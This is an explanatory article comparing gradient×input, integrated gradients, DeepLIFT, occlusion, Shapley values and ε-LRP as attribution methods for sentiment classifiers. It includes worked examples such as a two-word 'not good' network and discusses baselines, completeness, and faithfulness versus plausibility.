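# Why gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT highlight different words in sentiment examples, and what saliency maps show

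## How the three methods score the words of a review

A saliency map of a text highlights each word more or less strongly according to its attribution score, a number that represents the word's contribution to one output of a machine-learning model. Saliency maps are often used with sentiment classifiers, which label a film review positive or negative, partly because any reader has an opinion about which words express the praise. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are three common methods for computing the scores. All three build on the gradient of the model's output, but they often highlight different words in real reviews. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes the same inconsistency among attribution methods in general when they are applied to the same model and input.

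### The classifier and its gradient

A sentiment classifier first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 numbers in the base version of the BERT model). The network combines all the embeddings into a logit, a raw score for the class "positive" that can be any number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ then turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993.

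Write $x_{ij}$ for the $j$-th number in the embedding of token $i$, $x$ for all these numbers together, and $f(x)$ for the logit. The gradient is the collection of partial derivatives of $f$, one for each number. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, a University of Washington lecture, explain a partial derivative as sensitivity to a small change:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x + \epsilon\, e_{ij}) - f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

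Here $e_{ij}$ has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. If the derivative is 3, raising the input number in that place by 0.001 raises the logit by about 0.003. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the derivatives in one backward pass.

The experiments often use two collections of film reviews. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences of about 20 tokens, while IMDb contains whole reviews about ten times as long.

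The networks come in three types. A shallow network has very few layers between the words and the logit. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads the tokens in order and updates an internal state at each one, using gates that multiply signals. BERT is a transformer, a network that computes each token's representation from all the others. Google trained it on a large body of general text, and researchers then adapt it to reviews. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports an LSTM that labelled 87.8% of SST-2 and 91.9% of IMDb test texts correctly, and a BERT model that reached 93.1% and 93.5%. These models are old, but attribution research still relies on them. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares gradient×input with integrated gradients for BERT models on both datasets.

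### Gradient×input

Earlier saliency maps showed the gradient alone, often as an absolute value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that their maps of images improved substantially when they multiplied each derivative by the input value it belongs to. For a word in a review, the score is then

$$s_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}(x)$$

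Unlike the gradient alone, the product of gradient and input estimates how much the logit would drop if the word's embedding were set to zero. This is a first-order Taylor estimate, meaning a straight-line one, and it is exact in a linear model. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software library for attribution, points out that the gradient in a linear model is the input's coefficient, and that coefficient times input is what the input adds to the output.

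Networks are not linear, and the straight line can mislead. Most of the trouble shows up already with the simplest nonlinearity, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones by zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input and a single ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

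The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. The saturation problem appears at $x = 2$, where the derivative is 0 and gradient×input therefore gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient×input can also give a score much larger than the output it is meant to explain. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.99$ the score is 0. At $x = 10.01$ the derivative is 1, so the score is 10.01, although the output is only 0.01.

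### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and her co-authors designed DeepLIFT to repair both faults, by measuring slopes over a distance instead of at a point. The user chooses a baseline (they call it a reference), an input that stands for missing information, and runs it through the network to record the value at every unit. The review itself goes through the network too. Suppose that some nonlinearity $g$ receives $z'$ in the baseline run and $z$ in the run on the review. The Rescale rule assigns it the multiplier

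$$m = \frac{g(z) - g(z')}{z - z'}$$

which is the average slope of $g$ between the two values. (Where $z$ and $z'$ nearly coincide, the ordinary derivative takes over, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.) A backward pass then combines weights and multipliers exactly as backpropagation combines weights and derivatives. If $M_{ij}$ is the combined multiplier that arrives at $x_{ij}$, the score of the word is

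$$s_i = \sum_j (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})\, M_{ij}$$

In the saturated example, with a baseline of $x' = 0$, the ReLU receives 1 at the baseline and −1 at the actual input, so its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is $(0-1)/(-1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The two minus signs in $f$ cancel, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the whole rise in the output of $f$. For the ReLU with the threshold at 10, the score at $x = 10.01$ is 0.01, which is also the whole rise in output.

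The 2017 paper adds a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Captum supports only Rescale, according to its documentation, and from here on "DeepLIFT" means the Rescale version unless otherwise noted. Naming the rule still doesn't fully specify the computation, because *XAI-Units* (2025) reports a discrepancy between Captum's implementation and the original design on one family of test models.

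### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues agreed that using a baseline solves the saturation problem, but they objected that DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network is built. Their method, integrated gradients, averages ordinary gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input, with no special rules inside the network.

$$s_i = \sum_j (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

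In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. The paper recommends 20 to 300 steps, enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network required 100 to 1,000. In the saturated example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, get the same answer by adding up gradients at small steps.

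DeepLIFT gave 1 here as well, and the agreement is no accident. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to integrated gradients. It averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately, in one pass, where integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole function. But separate averages, once multiplied together and summed over the routes through a network, need not give the average of the whole. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

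$$A(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

A and B have the same output for every input. They could differ only where $x_1 < 1$, and both outputs are 0 there. Both outputs are 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are as follows.

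| Method | Network A | Network B | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |

In network A the outer ReLU receives −1 in the baseline run and 1 in the other, so its multiplier is ½ and $x_1$ gets $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$. In network B the outer ReLU starts from 0 and has a multiplier of 1. The averaging happens instead at the inner ReLU, whose output goes from 0 to 2 while its input goes from −1 to 2. Its multiplier is therefore ⅔, and $x_1$ gets $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. So the three methods give three different pairs of scores for network B, even though all the scores are calculated correctly.

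### What the scores have to add up to

Sundararajan and colleagues state the lessons of such cases as axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores.
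- Completeness: the scores must sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, $\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$.

Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity and completeness (called summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT paper) but not implementation invariance. Gradient×input satisfies implementation invariance, because it uses only the gradient and the input, but fails sensitivity and completeness.

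Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT loses completeness when a network multiplies signals together and the backward pass uses the product's ordinary derivative. This matters for text because the gates of an LSTM multiply signals. In their example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 2, but each input gets a score of 2, for a sum of 4. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products, which gives each factor half of their joint effect when both start from zero. With that rule, the scores are 1 and 1.

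Completeness lets each score be read as part of the difference in the logit between the review and the baseline. If the logit is 3 higher for the review and one word scores 1.2, that word accounts for 1.2 of the 3. But completeness doesn't determine how the difference is divided among the words. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assign the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives half to each. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients uses a straight path from baseline to input, but any smooth path would give complete and invariant scores. The argument for the straight path is that no other single path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs.

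The scores also depend on whether they add up to the change in the probability or the change in the logit. In an example from the 2016 paper, the logit is the sum of two inputs, each with a baseline of zero. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and the input of 100 scores 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each scores only 0.25 and appears less important. When the logit is scored instead, an input of 100 scores 100 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the logit.

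The scores also depend on the baseline, the input against which the review is compared. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose one by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Gradient×input implicitly uses zeros, since its Taylor estimate runs to an input of zeros. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues also favour all-zero embeddings. They argue that unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training, so a zero embedding can stand for a completely unimportant word, even though no actual text has zero embeddings. Bastings and colleagues list other candidates: the average embedding, the token for unknown words, and the mask token that stands in for hidden words in BERT's original training. Scores measured against zeros add up to a different logit difference than scores measured against mask tokens, so two maps by the same method can disagree solely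 because their baselines differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they want every study to report its baseline, path and propagation rule along with the map.

### From an embedding to one score per word

The formulas above sum a word's scores over $j$, the numbers within its embedding, but there are other ways to combine them. A BERT word has 768 of these scores, $u_{i1}, u_{i2}, \dots$, and a reader can use only one per word. Common options are the signed sum, the mean (which ranks words the same way as the sum when every embedding has the same number of dimensions), the L1 norm $\sum_j |u_{ij}|$ and the L2 norm $\sqrt{\sum_j u_{ij}^2}$.

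Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and one word in a review has the scores 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, while another has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The second word ranks higher by signed sum (0.6 to 0.2), but the first ranks higher by L2 norm (1.21 to 0.35). This is because the first word's two large scores have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel in the sum but both increase the norm.

With real models, the choice between taking the mean and taking a norm can affect the scores more than the choice of method. Bastings and colleagues added an artificial token to SST-2 that determined the label by itself, trained BERT on the result, and checked how often a map of the plain gradient ranked that token first. It did so 99% of the time with either norm, but only 41% to 43% of the time with the mean. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*,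 found a similar gap when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They scored English sentences and their translations with the same multilingual model and correlated the scores of matching words. For gradient×input, the correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm.

These results favour norms for finding the words that matter to BERT's output. But a norm is never negative, so a map built on norms cannot show whether a word pushed the logit up or down, and "superb" and "dreadful" may get the same colour. The scores also no longer add up to the change in output. The signed sum keeps both the direction of each word's effect and the correct total.

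### Local questions and contribution questions

The plain gradient and the three methods also differ in what they measure. Ancona and colleagues explain this with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\, x_1 + 10\, x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums invested in two assets. The gradient is a local measure of how much one more dollar in each asset would add, which is 1.05 dollars for the first and 10 for the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first asset and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed $1.05 \times 100{,}000 = 105{,}000$ dollars to the final capital and the second $10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$, which reverses the ranking. (The paper prints the second product as 1,000, a slip, since its own total is 115,000.)

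Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all address the contribution question, and in a linear model like this one, with a zero baseline, they give identical scores. Ancona and colleagues call them "global" methods, which is confusing because other authors use that word for explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The local question is an odd one for text because a word can't change by a tiny amount, as its embedding can, and Covert and Lee warn that small changes mean nothing for discrete features. Gradient×input differs from the other two methods because it uses only local information, the slope at the review itself, to answer the contribution question.

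Many of the experiments also include occlusion and LIME for comparison, neither of which needs gradients. Occlusion removes or replaces one word at a time and uses the change in output as that word's score. LIME makes many copies of the text, often a thousand or more, masks a random subset of the words in each, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores.

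Occlusion also has a saturation problem, although it seems the most direct method. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, the output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. Gradient×input also gives each 0, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with a zero baseline, give each ½. A classifier's output could saturate in the same way on a review that praises a film twice.

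### Faithfulness and plausibility

When the methods disagree, the map that looks most sensible may not be the most accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Bastings and colleagues cite the case of BERT classifiers trained on IMDb, which largely ignore the text of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". For such a review, a map that highlighted "tedious" and "wooden" instead of the rating would be plausible but unfaithful.

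Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of the maps has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who don't know how the model works can judge only whether a map matches their expectations, and people who already knew would not need the map. Measuring whether users perform better with the maps does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the good-looking maps and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility also affects which method ranks best. When Zaman and Belinkov ranked attribution methods by each property, different methods came first.

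Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful on every input. A map is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will deviate from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. They suggest that a method might fail on question answering and still be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews.

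## "Not good" worked by hand in a two-word classifier

Negation is enough to make the three methods disagree, and a classifier with a two-word vocabulary is small enough to check every step by hand. Suppose the classifier reads only "good" and "not", and each word's embedding is a single number. Let $g = 1$ if "good" is present and $g = 0$ if it is absent, and define $n$ the same way for "not". With one number per word, we don't have to choose between signed sums and norms, so any disagreement must come from the methods themselves. The baseline is (0, 0), an empty text.

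Let the logit be 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", and 0 for the empty text and for "not" alone. The probability of the positive class is then 0.73 for "good", 0.27 for "not good", and 0.5 for the other two.

### A network that multiplies

One way to get these logits is to multiply "good" by a factor that depends on "not":

$$f(g, n) = g\,(1 - 2n)$$

The factor is 1 when "not" is absent, so "good" counts in full, and −1 when "not" is present, which flips the sign. For the text "good", all three methods give 1 to "good" and 0 to "not". Their scores differ for "not good". Its logit is −1 and the baseline's is 0, so scores that satisfy completeness must sum to −1.

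Gradient×input needs the two derivatives at (1, 1):

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial g} = 1 - 2n = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial n} = -2g = -2$$

Both inputs are 1, so the scores are −1 for "good" and −2 for "not". They sum to −3, three times the actual change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives a business example of the same overshoot. A firm's spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. If the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. But if we multiply each derivative at the new values by the change in its quantity, the results add up to 130.5.

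Integrated gradients moves both inputs together from 0 to 1. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the derivatives are $1 - 2\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$, and the scores are their averages:

$$s_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0, \qquad s_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -2\alpha\, d\alpha = -1$$

The derivative for "good" starts at 1, when there is hardly any "not" to reverse it, and falls steadily to −1, so its positive and negative halves cancel. The scores sum to −1, as completeness requires.

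DeepLIFT's result depends on how it handles the multiplication. Its Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as the ReLU, and a product has two. Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary derivative for products, as the public DeepLIFT code did when they checked it in 2017. The derivative with respect to $g$ is $1 - 2n = -1$, and the derivative with respect to $n$ is $-2g = -2$. So "good" gets −1 and "not" gets −2, as with gradient×input, and completeness fails. BERT's attention layers and an LSTM's gates also multiply signals.

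### The same outputs from a ReLU

A ReLU can do the same job without any multiplication:

$$f(g, n) = g - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g + n - 1)$$

The ReLU's output is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so the network subtracts 2 from the logit only for "not good". All four possible texts have the same logits as before. The two networks differ only at inputs that no text can produce, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the product network's logit is 0 and the ReLU network's is 0.5.

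At (1, 1) the ReLU's input is 1, where its slope is 1. The derivatives are therefore $1 - 2 = -1$ for "good" and −2 for "not", and gradient×input again gives −1 and −2. Along the integrated gradients path, the ReLU's input is $2\alpha - 1$, which is negative on the first half and positive on the second. The derivative for "good" therefore changes from 1 to −1 at the midpoint, and the derivative for "not" changes from 0 to −2. Their averages are again 0 and −1.

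The ReLU's input rises from −1 in the baseline run to 1 in the run on "not good", while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its DeepLIFT multiplier is ½. "Good" gets $1 - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$ and "not" gets $-2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$. These scores match those from integrated gradients. They differ from DeepLIFT's scores on the product network, which matched those from gradient×input.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule agrees with integrated gradients here because the ReLU's input rises at a constant rate along the straight path, so the ReLU's average slope on the path equals its Rescale multiplier. The two methods agree for any baseline, as long as every nonlinearity receives a weighted sum of the inputs and the network only adds up the results. When one nonlinearity feeds another, the methods can give different attributions, as they did in the pair of networks from Sundararajan and colleagues.

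Since the product network and the ReLU network are different functions between the four texts, one could blame that difference for DeepLIFT's switch. A third version rules this out:

$$f(g, n) = g - (g + n)^2 + g^2 + n^2$$

Expanding the square gives $g - 2gn$, which equals the product network's function for every real input. But a square has only one input, so the Rescale rule applies to it. As $g + n$ goes from 0 to 2, its square goes from 0 to 4, so the multiplier is 2. The squares of $g$ and $n$ each go from 0 to 1, so their multipliers are 1. "Good" gets $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ and "not" gets $-2 + 1 = -1$. The product rule in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT also gives 0 and −1.

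*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) warns that DeepLIFT could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks. The difference is larger here, where rewriting the product as squares halves the score of "not" and changes the score of "good" from −1 to 0.

### Removing one word or sharing out the change

Occlusion uses only the network's outputs. Removing "good" from "not good" leaves "not", with a logit of 0, so "good" scores −1 − 0 = −1. Removing "not" leaves "good", with a logit of 1, so "not" scores −1 − 1 = −2. Gradient×input gives the same scores. Ancona and colleagues show that a word's occlusion score is its input times the average derivative as that input moves from zero to its actual value, with the other inputs fixed. In the product network, the derivative for "good" depends only on $n$ and the derivative for "not" only on $g$. Each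 derivative therefore stays constant as its own word's input changes, so its value at the review equals the average.

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Here, a word's score is the change in the output when that word is added to the baseline, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words. If "good" comes first, it raises the logit from 0 to 1, and "not" then lowers it by 2. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the logit by 1. The averages are $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$ for "good" and $(-2 + 0)/2 = -1$ for "not", which match the integrated gradients scores.

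| Method | Product network ("good", "not") | ReLU network ("good", "not") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
| Occlusion | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
| DeepLIFT | −1, −2 | 0, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Shapley value | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

None of the five methods gives a third answer that many readers would probably expect, 1 for "good" and −2 for "not", since "good" is praise and "not" reverses it. This division is complete, and it is the one that results when "good" comes first.

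*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) explains where the two sets of scores come from by splitting an output into the effect each input has on its own and the joint effects that need several inputs at once. In "not good", the effect of "good" on its own is 1 and that of "not" is 0. The logit is −1, so the joint effect must be −2. Occlusion gives all of the −2 to both words, so "good" scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and "not" scores $0 - 2 = -2$. This counts the joint effect twice, and the scores sum to −3 instead of −1. The Shapley value gives each word half of the joint effect, so "good" scores 0 and "not" scores −1. Integrated gradients divides a joint term in proportion to the power of each input in it. In $-2gn$ both powers are 1, so each word again gets half.

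The overcount grows with the number of inputs involved. Deng and colleagues imagine a classifier for pictures of study rooms whose output is 3 for a book, plus 2 if a desk, a lamp and a book are all present. When all three are present, the Shapley value gives 3⅔ to the book and ⅔ each to the desk and the lamp, which add up to the output of 5. Occlusion gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp, which add up to 9.

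Deng and colleagues test a method's faithfulness by whether it assigns each input's own effect to that input alone and divides each joint effect exactly once among the inputs involved. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value pass, but occlusion fails. Deng and colleagues also pass DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, but it fails in the product network, where it uses the ordinary derivative and so gives each word the full −2 instead of dividing it between them.

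This test assumes that the scores should add up to the whole change from the baseline, but some people may want to know something else. An editor who can delete one word from "not good" needs scores of −1 for "good" and −2 for "not", because deleting "good" raises the logit by 1 and deleting "not" raises it by 2. If "good" scored 0, the editor would wrongly expect that deleting it leaves the logit unchanged. The editor can't add −1 and −2 to predict the effect of deleting both words, because that raises the logit by 1, not 3.

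No single pair of scores can serve both purposes, because the scores would have to be −1 for "good" and −2 for "not", which add up to −3, and also sum to −1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that a model has to behave linearly if one number per input is to predict the effect of removing any subset of the inputs.

One solution is to score pairs of words as well. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) argues that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the sentiment word it modifies, and that a network needs fixing if no such interaction is detectable. In the two-word classifier, the interaction is the joint effect of −2. A saliency map with one score per word has to include this effect in the scores of "good" and "not", and the methods do this differently.

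An advantage of the Shapley value is that it doesn't depend on how the network is built. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out that it depends only on the outputs with each input either fully present or at its baseline value, and the product and ReLU networks have the same four outputs. But calculating it for $d$ words requires $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ differences between outputs, or about 10 million for a sentence of 20 words. The name also covers several methods, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, find that versions that treat the model and the training data differently give very different results. The version used here, which replaces absent words with a baseline, is what they call Baseline Shapley.

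### Two words of praise

Joint effects also explain saturation. Take the capped sum of two inputs again, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two words of praise, either of which is enough for the full score:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

For a review that contains both words, at (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1. The ReLU's slope there is 0, so gradient×input gives each word 0. Between the baseline and the review, the input falls from 1 to −1 and crosses zero halfway, so the ReLU's average slope is ½. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT therefore both give each word 0.5.

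When a review repeats its praise, each of the two words has an effect of 1 on its own, and their joint effect is −1 because the second word adds nothing to the first. Occlusion adds the whole joint effect to each word's own effect and gives 0 and 0, while the Shapley value adds half and gives 0.5 and 0.5. Occlusion counts the joint effect twice, which makes its scores too large in total for "not good" and too small in total here.

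A drawback of completeness in this case is that a word's score falls as the reviewer adds more praise, though the classifier treats each word just as before. With three words of praise under the same cap, integrated gradients gives each of them ⅓, and with ten it gives each 0.1. A pale "superb" in an enthusiastic review may therefore have the same effect on its own as a bright one in a lukewarm review.

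*Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports a similar pattern for negative words in sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using integrated gradients and an extension of it that scores pairs of words. Each negative word got a less negative score than it would have had on its own, so the interactions between them were positive. In one sentence, "nonprofessional" had a negative effect by itself, but the surrounding words outweighed that effect and made the word's total score positive.

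An example from images suggests that saturation can make two methods rank the same inputs differently. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. They then set pixels to zero one at a time, following each ranking. Occlusion's top pixels changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation is that each pixel in the middle may matter little while the others are still there, although removing many of them together lowers the output. This is only one picture, but the two-word formula behaves the same way, since deleting one word of praise changes nothing unless the other is also deleted, which removes the whole score.

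### A different baseline

All the scores so far measure a text against (0, 0). Suppose instead that the placeholder for missing words still carries half the signal of "good", as a mask token might if the classifier treated it as mildly positive. The baseline is then $g = 0.5$, $n = 0$. In the product network its logit is 0.5, so complete scores for "not good" have to sum to −1.5. On the path, $g$ goes from 0.5 to 1 while $n$ goes from 0 to 1:

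$$s_{\text{good}} = 0.5 \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0, \qquad s_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -2\,(0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\, d\alpha = -1.5$$

Integrated gradients now gives "not" a score of −1.5 instead of −1, with the same text and the same network. DeepLIFT multiplies its −1 for "good" by a difference of 0.5, which gives −0.5 for "good" and leaves "not" at −2. Gradient×input uses a built-in baseline of zeros, so its scores stay at −1 for "good" and −2 for "not". All three methods now give different scores for the product network, where two of them agreed before.

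With the new baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give different scores in the ReLU network. The ReLU switches on a third of the way along the path, so integrated gradients gives −⅙ to "good" and −1⅓ to "not", while the Shapley value gives 0 and −1.5. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods are sure to agree exactly when the function is a sum of two parts. One part can multiply different inputs together but raises no input above the first power, and the other adds up separate functions of single inputs. The product network has this form, so its two sets of scores match for every baseline. The ReLU network doesn't, and its scores matched at (0, 0) only because of that particular baseline.

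The baseline can also be another text. For "not good" in the product network, integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Baseline | Logit of baseline | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Half of "good" (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "good" (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| "not" (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's output is close to zero. That check excludes the baselines with half or all of "good". The empty text and "not" both pass, but the map highlights only "not" with the first baseline and only "good" with the second. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, which favours the empty text. Ancona and colleagues call the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary.

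The last two rows of the table also contain occlusion's scores, −2 for "not" and −1 for "good". When the baseline differs from the text in only one word, completeness requires that word's attribution to equal the entire change in output, which is what occlusion measures. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives ½ and ½ from a baseline of (0, 0) but 0 and 1 from (1, 0). They consider both answers valid, each for its own comparison.

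## Film-review networks of 2018: agreement in a shallow network, divergence in an LSTM

The two-word classifier proves that the methods can disagree, but its weights were chosen by hand. In a 2018 conference paper, Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on a shallow network and an LSTM, both trained on IMDb reviews. All the methods agreed on the shallow network, but DeepLIFT differed from integrated gradients on the LSTM. To explain such results, they first rewrite the methods in a common form.

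### One backward pass with different slopes

In a network without products, every route from an input number to the logit passes through weights and nonlinearities. The chain rule multiplies everything along a route and then adds up the routes:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{p} \Big(\prod_{w \in p} w\Big)\Big(\prod_{z \in p} m(z)\Big)$$

Here $p$ runs over the routes from $x_{ij}$ to the logit, $w$ runs over the weights on a route, and $m(z)$ is the slope used at a nonlinearity that receives the value $z$. If $m$ is the ordinary derivative, $M_{ij}$ is the gradient. The modified chain rule of Ancona and colleagues allows other slopes, and using the Rescale multiplier as $m$ gives DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients keeps the ordinary derivative but averages the resulting gradient over many points on the path.

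The modified chain rule also covers ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015. This method starts with the logit itself as the "relevance" of the output unit and hands it down layer by layer. If unit $j$ receives $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, then each unit $i$ below it gets a share in proportion to what it sent:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j$$

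The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This recipe uses no gradient, but Ancona and colleagues prove that, when $\epsilon$ is negligible, its result equals the input times $M_{ij}$ with the slope $m = g(z)/z$, the output of the nonlinearity $g$ divided by its input. A few lines of code that replace each nonlinearity's derivative are therefore enough to compute ε-LRP or DeepLIFT in a standard library.

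This table compares the slopes at a single nonlinearity, whose input is $z'$ in the baseline run and $z$ in the run on the review.

| Nonlinearity | $z'$ | $z$ | Gradient×input | DeepLIFT | ε-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.099 | 0.199 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50.25 |

For a ReLU, $g(z)/z$ equals the derivative, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. So ε-LRP and gradient×input give the same scores in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. A sigmoid, however, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, and dividing 0.5 by a tiny number gives an enormous slope. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with such nonlinearities, and they suspect that these slopes concentrate the scores on a few inputs.

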